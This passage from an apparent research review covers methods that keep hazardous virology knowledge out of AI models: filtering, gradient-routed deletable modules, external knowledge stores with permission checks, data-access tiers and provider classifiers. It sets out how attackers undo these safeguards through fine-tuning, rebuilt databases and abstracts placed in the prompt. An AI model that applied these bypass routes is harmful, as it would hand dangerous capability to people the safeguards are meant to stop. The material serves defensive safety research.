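The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In the protein models, the share of the pretraining text needed for recovery grew with size, and Maiwald and colleagues note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding in language models. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for filtering alone fit Rathi and Radford's finding, since the attacker needed slightly fewer tokens for the largest model than for the smallest, although the largest model's pretraining text was about nine times as long. A larger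 filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a smaller one is and still be no harder to retrain, because it learns more from each token. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that an attack takes 7,000 times as much training.

Even for a much larger model, with 300 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the same 305 million tokens would cost only about $1,800 at $4 per chip-hour. The attacker would need many chips at once and might need more text, but a well-funded group could still afford several times that amount.

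### Text, skill and checking the result

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be the main bottleneck. Creating the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. The difficulty of getting this data is a better argument for filtering than the price of chips, though the estimate is uncertain. The $200,000 also paid for writing the exams, which an attacker doesn't need, and the fine-tuning texts were existing scientific papers. But dangerous material may be harder to find and recognise than the papers used in its place. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the effect of data collection effort on what a model learns is not well understood.

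For protein models, this barrier is low because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling access to data that isn't yet public, since their models relied on sequences from a viral family to predict it well. Such controls could limit what future models learn about newly studied viruses, but would not affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

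Fine-tuning also takes skill, though less than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open-weight biological models as a risk from language models. It predicts that filtering will slow or deter attackers but not block them. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of agents on a harder task, recreating a biological model from limited published information. The institute expects agents to get better at this. An agent that can rebuild a model from a description should have little trouble running a standard fine-tuning script on an existing one, so a lack of programming skill is a poor long-term safeguard.

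Expertise in biology may matter for longer. The researchers could tell how well each attack had worked because they had an unfiltered model and an answer key. An attacker has no unfiltered copy of the same model, and a good score on a public exam wouldn't show that the model's advice works in a laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues caution that no benchmark yet connects the scores of protein models to biological risk. A partly retrained model may give fluent answers that are wrong in an essential detail. A virologist might notice the error, but the novices who would gain the most from the model would be the least able to check it.

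Filtering protects best against people working alone. A capable group has to collect the text, train the model and check the answers only once. If it then shares the retrained weights, everyone who downloads them skips all three steps.

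## Confining the knowledge to modules that can be deleted

Modular methods aim to provide one model for the public and another for a vetted laboratory without the second training run that filtering would require. The developer trains once on all the text, concentrates knowledge of the sensitive subject in a designated set of weights, and deletes those weights from the public copy. In a Tiered Language Model, by contrast, the public file still contains weights trained on the private material, and people lack only the key. Deletion gives less protection the more the rest of the network also learns about the subject during training.

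### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, any piece of text can change any weight. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes according to what the text is about. In simplified form,

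change in a weight = −(learning rate) × m × gradient

where m is 1 if the weight may learn from this text and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, but only some of them learn from the result.

To remove a subject, the developer first adds new neurons to some of the network's layers. During training, text on that subject updates the new neurons, while the original neurons in those layers learn little or nothing from it. The developer then deletes the new neurons and briefly trains the remaining model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

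Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The model was meant to forget every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, data filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although both methods treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep.

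They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The new neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories. When the model later trains on an unlabelled forest story, those neurons are still active and already help to predict it, which leaves less error for the original neurons to learn from. In another experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the team had not routed.

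They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first hurt the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of biology papers. The team then repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. After that, its error was 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion, and 0.18 higher on biology papers. The gap was similar when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than those words. But the deletion had raised the error on biology papers by 1.69, so a little training reversed most of the effect.

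### Why unlabelled text settles in the removable part

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which disturbed what other weights learned and still let forget text update some of the weights the developer keeps. Selective Gradient Masking calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those for the kept weights to zero. It divides the training text into three groups.

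| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget domain | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model learns to work without the removable part by training on text labelled as other subjects, so deleting that part does less damage. The developer can leave text unlabelled if the classifier is unsure about it.

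To measure leakage, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After that part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was less than 1 per cent. A filter with the same missing labels would have let the model learn normally from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all are tiny by current standards.

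Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of the network. Relative to that part's size, Spanish text changed the removable part far more than English text did. This fits the explanation that once labelled text has made a group of neurons good at a subject, similar text keeps training the same neurons.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives their results as effective compute, as a percentage of the compute used to train the unfiltered model.

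| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |

The filtered models exceed 100 per cent on general knowledge because the training time freed by filtering went to other articles. Masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But a developer who wants the model to be good at medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which kept nearly all the medical knowledge and left only a little more biology than masking did.

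Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each had to be fine-tuned on 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

Even before the deletion, however, the model was too poor at biology to be of much use to a biology laboratory, with effective compute of only 15 per cent on the subject. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights raised this to 70 per cent, but 12 per cent remained after deletion. A developer therefore has to balance how much biology knowledge the laboratory's version has against how much remains in the public version.

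### GRAM and its alternatives

Roland and colleagues designed their module method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to provide many versions of one model. They add a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the combined output of the neurons in a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ module₁(x) + m₂ module₂(x) + m₃ module₃(x) + m₄ module₄(x)

Here x is the input to these neurons, the core is the general-purpose neurons, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The label on the text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer decides which are on afterwards.

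When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The error always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time. In the main experiment, the probability was 0.5, so these general weights learned from about half of such text. Anthropic's description of them as frozen on it is a simplification. On general text, the core learns as usual. In a fifth of these steps, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and trained, which makes the core work well with or without the modules.

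The team used the children's stories to test how often sensitive text should update the core. They measured performance as a compute ratio, where an ordinary, fully trained model scores 1. When sensitive text never updated the core, the ratio was 0.88 on topics whose modules they kept and 0.69 on topics whose modules they deleted. When it always updated the core, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Updating the core more often improved performance on the kept topics but made knowledge of the deleted topics harder to remove, much as in the Wikipedia experiment.

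The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. For LoRA, they trained a model without the sensitive text, froze it, and trained a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the forget domain. The table shows compute ratios for the children's stories, using models with about 26 million parameters. A good method scores high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

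| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. LoRA removed the topics most thoroughly but was noticeably worse at general stories.

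The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects with about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones. Without them, deleting the virology module might only have made the model worse at predicting citations and section headings.

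GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering's on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce a general model and one model for each subject, while GRAM and LoRA each used the compute of one run. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed subject brought the performance of MaxEnt's model back close to the full model's. The other three methods resisted this attack about equally well, but it was a weak one.

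These results give developers little reason to choose GRAM over LoRA, which works with an ordinary model. The team notes that LoRA suited the small amounts of sensitive text used in the tests, and that its adapters might not have enough capacity for much more. In a smaller experiment, the team also built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained extra neurons the way it usually trained adapters. The training method affected the results more than the kind of module did.

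### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with sensitive text kept at 1 per cent of the general text. At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering, and both fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning ordinary language, which no method removes, while a large one also learns a good deal of virology.

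Larger models also recovered less of the deleted knowledge after fine-tuning, but the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size. That was about 1.3 per cent of the training text on each subject for the 800-million-parameter model and only about 0.2 per cent for the 5-billion-parameter model. A fairer test would give the attacker more text as the model grows. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

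Roland and colleagues still found that their larger models were better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than their smaller ones. A developer therefore can't assume that deleting a module will keep a much larger model below a fixed level of danger, and would have to test what the model can still do without it.

### Combining modules

Four modules can give all sixteen versions of a model from one training run, but only if they don't interfere with each other. To test this, the team compared a model's virology performance with only the virology module on and with all four on. GRAM did equally well in both cases, even though training had never used all four modules at once. With LoRA, adding all four adapters together made performance worse on every subject. The published comparisons cover only no modules, single modules and all four, so good performance with two or three is plausible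 but not shown.

The method also worked with more topics in the children's stories. With 4 to 20 modules, the ratio on general stories stayed around 0.88, and the ratio on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74. A developer can turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, which gives the model partial knowledge of the subject without affecting general performance.

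Deletable modules let a hosted service use one set of weights for customers with different permissions, but anyone who steals a copy of the weights gets every module.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the team withheld half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on the core and every module and trained them all on it. In models with 400 million parameters, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. To get good results, the team had to shrink each module to 1.25 per cent of the usual number of neurons in a layer, from about 10 per cent in the main experiment.

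Absorption probably explains this result, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed it. The result is encouraging because real labels always contain mistakes. But the team withheld labels regardless of content, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier's mistakes are more systematic. If it labels papers but misses lecture transcripts, the module may not absorb the knowledge in the transcripts as well. The team lists this as an open question.

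The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier, although the model was small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. But it studies unwanted behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

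### Separate parts for separate sources

Other methods divide a model by the source of its training text. One is FlexOlmo, a 2025 design by Shi and others. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. FlexOlmo gives each data source its own expert, so deleting the expert removes the source. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) object in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that such strict separation prevents the model from learning jointly across sources.

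Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own expert and has no large shared core, and found it inefficient. On the children's stories, its compute ratio was only 0.25 for general stories and 0.18 for kept topics. Each expert had to learn basic English again, and some had little text to learn it from.

Ghosal and colleagues developed their own method, NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 pool neurons that are active whenever the model trains on that article. Different articles can share neurons, so the model doesn't need a separate module for each one.

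Both the shared neurons and the selected 100 can learn from the article. Other articles keep changing the shared neurons but rarely use the same 100, so a fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in those 100. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. This is useful for removing a publisher's text, but not for removing dangerous virology, because the important facts appear in many papers.

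A developer could instead treat a whole subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, and sorted the rest of the model's training text into 5,000 clusters. With the books' neurons turned off, the model predicted the books about as well as a model trained without them, and both learned the knowledge through fine-tuning at about the same rate. When the knowledge was removed with the unlearning method NPO instead, fine-tuning restored it within ten steps. The developer still has to choose the sources before training, and the team has no solution for a removal request that doesn't match one of them.

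### Instruction tuning and finished models

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never. One obstacle is that Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Doing so requires further training on instructions and answers, which could either strengthen the separation or teach the core what the developer wanted to keep in a module. They also measured how well a model predicts text, so their results don't show whether the model could help with a laboratory task.

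*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on instruction tuning. Its method, REX, also avoids training from scratch. REX adds eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer of a finished model, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than ordinary text does. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the original ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what remains. Putting the new experts back gives the version for trusted users.

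With the new experts removed, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 32.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio, down from 83.2. With them restored, it scored 80.8. Its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 without the new experts and to 80.1 with them.

On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. RMU then lowered it to 29.6 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from RMU, whose effects a little fine-tuning can usually reverse.

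Jin and colleagues next trained the models on 250 million tokens of instruction data, leaving out the life-science material. The public version of Qwen's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, while the score of a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3. The public version of Intern-S2 scored 55.0. These results suggest that a developer can turn a modular model into an assistant and keep some of the separation.

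This result is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do. The team left the new experts in place during instruction tuning and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that the model relearned. An attacker who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so anything the attacker teaches the model goes into weights that the attacker keeps.

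REX also lowered Qwen's score on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. But the team's general tests did not include programming, the ability most likely to suffer.

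## Keeping the knowledge in an external store

A virology module can leak along with the rest of the weights. An external store keeps the knowledge in a separate database, and the provider decides which entries each user's questions can retrieve. This protects the knowledge only if the model hasn't also memorised it, and models memorise a good deal of their data in ordinary training.

### One query, step by step

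Suppose a researcher at a vetted laboratory asks a hosted model when scientists first isolated the Zika virus. The model looks up the answer in an external store, following a research design called LMLM, described below. The example adds a permission check and a log of the kind that *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes for sensitive pathogen data.

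The model begins its answer with "Scientists first isolated the Zika virus in" and then produces a special token that signals a lookup, followed by a short query that names a subject (Zika virus) and a relation (year of first isolation). The provider's software pauses the model, turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the corresponding list for each database entry. It discards any entry whose similarity falls below a set threshold.

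Before returning the best match, the software compares the entry's label with the permissions of the user's account. It has to take the user's identity from the login, since anyone can type that they are a virologist. If the account has permission, the software inserts "1947" into the text and the model continues from there. Otherwise it can return "unknown", as it does when no entry matches, so the user can't tell whether the entry exists.

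The software then logs the account, the time, the query and the entry it returned. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking such logs for warning signs, like a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves their employer. They also suggest limiting how much each account can fetch and planting decoys, false records that legitimate projects would have no reason to open.

A jailbreak can change how a model behaves, but it can't make the model reveal text it never received. This is the main advantage of an external store over refusals, and it disappears if the same fact is also in the model's weights.

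### Training a model not to memorise

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. RAG doesn't require any change to pretraining, so the model keeps whatever it has memorised. If a provider removed every virology paper from the collection, the model could still answer many virology questions from memory.

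Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed pretraining. Their design, later renamed the Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), separates general knowledge from specific facts. From a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model should learn that people have mothers and are born in a particular place, but look up the date, the town and the mother's name.

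The team had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, each as a subject, a relation and a value. They fine-tuned smaller models on these examples and used them to annotate the whole training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a copy of the corpus with a lookup inserted at each fact. The team then trained the model on this copy, so that it learned to write the queries. They masked every value that a lookup returned from the loss, using the same kind of masking that Rathi and Radford used for medical text, so memorising Napoleon's birthday, for example, would not lower the model's loss.

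The lookups made small models much more accurate. On FactScore, which measures the share of true statements in biographies a model writes, an LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 per cent. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 14.0 per cent, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0 per cent.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a version from July 2026, can store any short piece of text instead of only subject–relation–value facts. The software uses the model's activations at the lookup token as the query, so the model no longer writes one. Training brings these activations close to those for a written question with the same answer. Wikipedia supplied about 240 million entries, and a large collection of educational web pages brought the total to 2.2 billion. With lookups, a model of 360 million parameters scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of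 difficult factual questions, which is about the same as GPT-4o mini.

Co-LMLM links each entry to its source document, so a provider could restrict everything from one paper at once. But its queries are lists of numbers, so a log would show the text the model received but not the query in readable form. Fine-tuning the model also changes the activations used for searching, and Feldman and colleagues have not yet worked out how to adapt the database to that change. A developer would need to solve that problem before turning such a model into an assistant.

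### Unlearning by deleting entries

Removing a fact from either system means deleting its entry, with no further training. Both teams tested this on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it had to forget ten, or 5 per cent. A statistical test compares the result with a model that never learned about those ten. If the p-value is above 0.05, the difference is not significant and the forgetting counts as successful.

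Both LMLM and Co-LMLM passed without losing any general ability, while the unlearning method NPO made the model worse at other things. This comparison favours the databases somewhat, because their developers first had to annotate the text and train the model to use lookups, whereas NPO works on an ordinary model. The facts were also invented, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that success with such facts is weak evidence about virology learned in pretraining.

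Feldman and colleagues also measured what a pretrained model knows without its database, by preventing it from producing the lookup token. The table shows the results for the 360-million-parameter model trained on web text. TriviaQA consists of general trivia questions, PopQA of questions mostly about obscure subjects, and T-REx of factual statements for the model to complete.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | T-REx | FactScore |
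|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-LMLM with database | 36.9 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM without database | 9.2 | 17.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary model, same training text | 18.6 | 18.9 | 50.5 | 11.9 |

The fall from the first row to the second mostly shows how much the database adds, though Feldman and colleagues take it as evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights. The ordinary model is a better comparison, because it shows what the weights would have held without the new training. Without its database, Co-LMLM scored about half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA and about a third lower on T-REx. It scored only slightly lower on PopQA, where the ordinary model was already weak, and higher on FactScore.

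The earlier LMLM shows a similar pattern. Without its database, it scored 38.5 on T-REx, compared with 52.0 for an ordinary model. Some of the answers are easy to guess, such as the profession of an Indian film figure, so the score doesn't all come from memorised facts. Still, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

### Facts rebuilt from neighbouring entries

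After a fact is deleted from the database, the model may still answer correctly from its weights or from another entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tried to separate these two possibilities. They asked the 382-million-parameter LMLM about each fact with the database intact, again after deleting the fact and every version of it under another name, and a third time with the deletions in place and lookups disabled. A correct answer in the third condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model is right after the deletions but wrong once lookups are disabled, the remaining entries must have helped.

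The audit included 12,228 such tests, counting different wordings of a question separately. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 per cent of them, or about 13 cases. This is far lower than the T-REx results would suggest. One reason may be that disabled lookups in the audit returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to guess. The audit also required a closer match than T-REx, which accepts the right word anywhere among the first five. The result is therefore good evidence that the model rarely gives a deleted fact, but weaker evidence that the weights contain no trace of it. The audit also used only prompts, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning could recover more deleted facts.

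The model got more of the deleted facts right when lookups were switched on. In one example, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model used another entry that gave Washington as the seat of the US government. The table shows the share of deleted facts that the model still got right. The last four databases are small ones that Raeesi and Roed built to test different kinds of overlap.

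| Database | Deleted facts still answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | 0.7 |
| One plain entry per fact | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers | 7.2 |
| Other entries that lead to the same answer | 13.6 |

The worst case is more serious than it looks from the 13.6 per cent figure, because the model had correctly answered only about a third of the questions on that kind of database before the deletion. Deleting the facts therefore removed only about three-fifths of its correct answers, compared with nearly all of them on the original database. Scientific papers often report the same finding in different words, so a virology database might be closer to the worst case.

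The audit software's settings may have made the problem worse, since it returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. A provider that values security over always having an answer could return nothing instead. Raeesi and Roed also suggest deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target, or storing alternative names as links to a single record. They haven't tested either idea, and deleting nearby entries would remove some harmless ones too.

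Hiding an entry from some users creates the same difficulty as deleting it, because a paraphrase left open to everyone still reveals the fact. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, more than the model, determines what the system forgets. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) raises a similar concern about government databases. Records that each carry little risk could, when combined, let someone infer characteristics of a pathogen that no single database reveals.

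### What a store can hold

A store works best for knowledge that people can write down as separate items, such as a measured value, a genome sequence or a whole paper. LMLM handles only the simplest kind, facts about named things. RAG has an advantage for longer material because it returns whole passages. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with models of about 355 million parameters, an ordinary model with four Wikipedia articles in its prompt scored 75.8 on T-REx, and LMLM scored 58.7. LMLM did better on biographies, with a FactScore of 23.9 against 20.1.

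Skills are harder to store in a database than facts. A database can hold a laboratory protocol, but knowing what to change when the protocol fails takes judgement that a model develops over a lot of training. Similarly, a database can list known software flaws but can't store the ability to find new ones. It also can't stop a model from combining two permitted facts to infer a restricted one.

Marking facts also leaves the text around them in the training data. An LMLM trained on virology papers would skip the marked values, but it would still learn the rest of each sentence, including how researchers design experiments and which results they consider important. A developer worried about virology would do better to filter the papers out of training and keep them only in the store. The vetted laboratory would have a model that can consult the papers but has never learned from them. That may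 be enough for finding a particular result, but a scientist who wants help planning a research project would probably find it less helpful than a model trained on the papers.

Such a model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. A model that knows very little virology may be worse at noticing when it needs a lookup, but none of the LMLM experiments tested this. They used ordinary facts about people, places and films, in models with at most about a billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the approach would work for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

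### When the text comes from somewhere else

A store is useful to a laboratory because the model can use text it is given, but the same ability weakens filtering as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 abstracts from the papers behind WMDP-Bio. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each abstract, meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

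Filtered models did well on the open-book test. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented them from giving the right answer even when the prompt contained it. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. This is probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstract provides the facts that filtering kept out.

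The test made the attacker's task easy because each prompt already contained the one abstract that answered the question. Someone with a real project would have to find the right papers, choose between conflicting results and fill in the steps the papers leave out. A more capable model could help with all of this, so the results for these 6.9-billion-parameter models may understate the problem for larger ones.

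Circuit breaking also conflicts with the purpose of a store, because a model that can't process virology text is no use to a laboratory with permission to retrieve that text. A provider could keep a circuit-broken copy for the public and an unprotected one for the laboratory, but would then have to maintain two sets of weights.

The same weakness affects any filtered model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI agents often have search tools, and cite earlier work showing that models frequently behave less safely when they can retrieve documents. The provider of a hosted model can screen search results before the model reads them, but the user of a downloaded model chooses the search tool and can remove any screening.

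Models designed around an external store may be especially easy to supply with new knowledge. Adding documents to Co-LMLM's database requires marking the facts in them and running the text through the model once, with no further training. This is convenient for a hospital that wants to add its own guidelines. But if a developer released such a model without its virology database, someone with a collection of virology papers could build a replacement database the same way.

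A provider's permission check therefore protects only information that people can't easily get elsewhere. It could matter for unpublished data or a carefully organised collection, but much less for papers that anyone can find with a search engine.

### Restricting the most hazardous datasets

Because a provider can't control what is already online, some researchers propose restricting hazardous data before anyone publishes it. The AI Security Institute found that fine-tuning can undo filtering in protein models, which strengthens their case because an attacker needs suitable data to fine-tune. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern is mainly about specialised biological models, not standard versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

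Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. Each level's controls add to those of the level below.

| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
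| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England analyse health records this way. For AI, the environment would also need enough computing power to train models. Researchers couldn't take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so the model would in effect become a hosted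 service.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues from retraining their protein models on public sequences. It would become more useful as laboratories produce measurements that existing databases lack.

The levels are also based on the assumption that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn to predict it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise in this way. Maiwald and colleagues found that measurements from non-viral proteins restored part of their filtered model's ability on viral proteins, which gives some reason for concern.

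The scheme would need new legislation to bind all scientists, including those in private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board to set the rules. They also want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because committees that control access to human genetic data sometimes take months. The United States has nothing like this yet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy from July 2026 on high-risk life-science research does not cover most purely computational work.

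Congress is also considering a bill to make biological data easier to use. According to *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), the bill would have the Department of Energy create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data. EBRC supports connecting federal databases but warns that, without tiered controls, the combined system would give bad actors a single target.

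The hardest case for any such scheme is a new epidemic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that a panel would probably act too slowly. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using it and early studies of the virus's spike protein before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, so a panel would have had to release them while nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic exception would be faster, but it would open the data to everyone just when a dangerous new virus was drawing the most attention.

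## Controls at the provider's service: classifiers and vetted access

A permission check on a database controls only what a model can look up. A provider that hosts a model can also check who is asking, what they ask and what the model writes back. The leading developers rely on such checks because their models already contain much knowledge that people could misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of OpenAI's latest flagship model, the model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test with its biology classifiers switched off, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts.

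### The route of a request

The provider's software first looks up the user's account, which may have a verified identity or an employer's approval, and applies the safeguards for that account. An input classifier then scores the prompt for signs of a dangerous request. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model.

If the prompt gets through, the main model may still refuse because of its training. If it answers, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and can stop the answer partway. The provider also records the exchange so that software or staff can later look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that none of these layers is a perfect defence alone.

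How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose a classifier and the model's own refusals each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they always fail on the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, the same as with a single layer.

### Training classifiers from written rules

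Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a constitution. Its list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.

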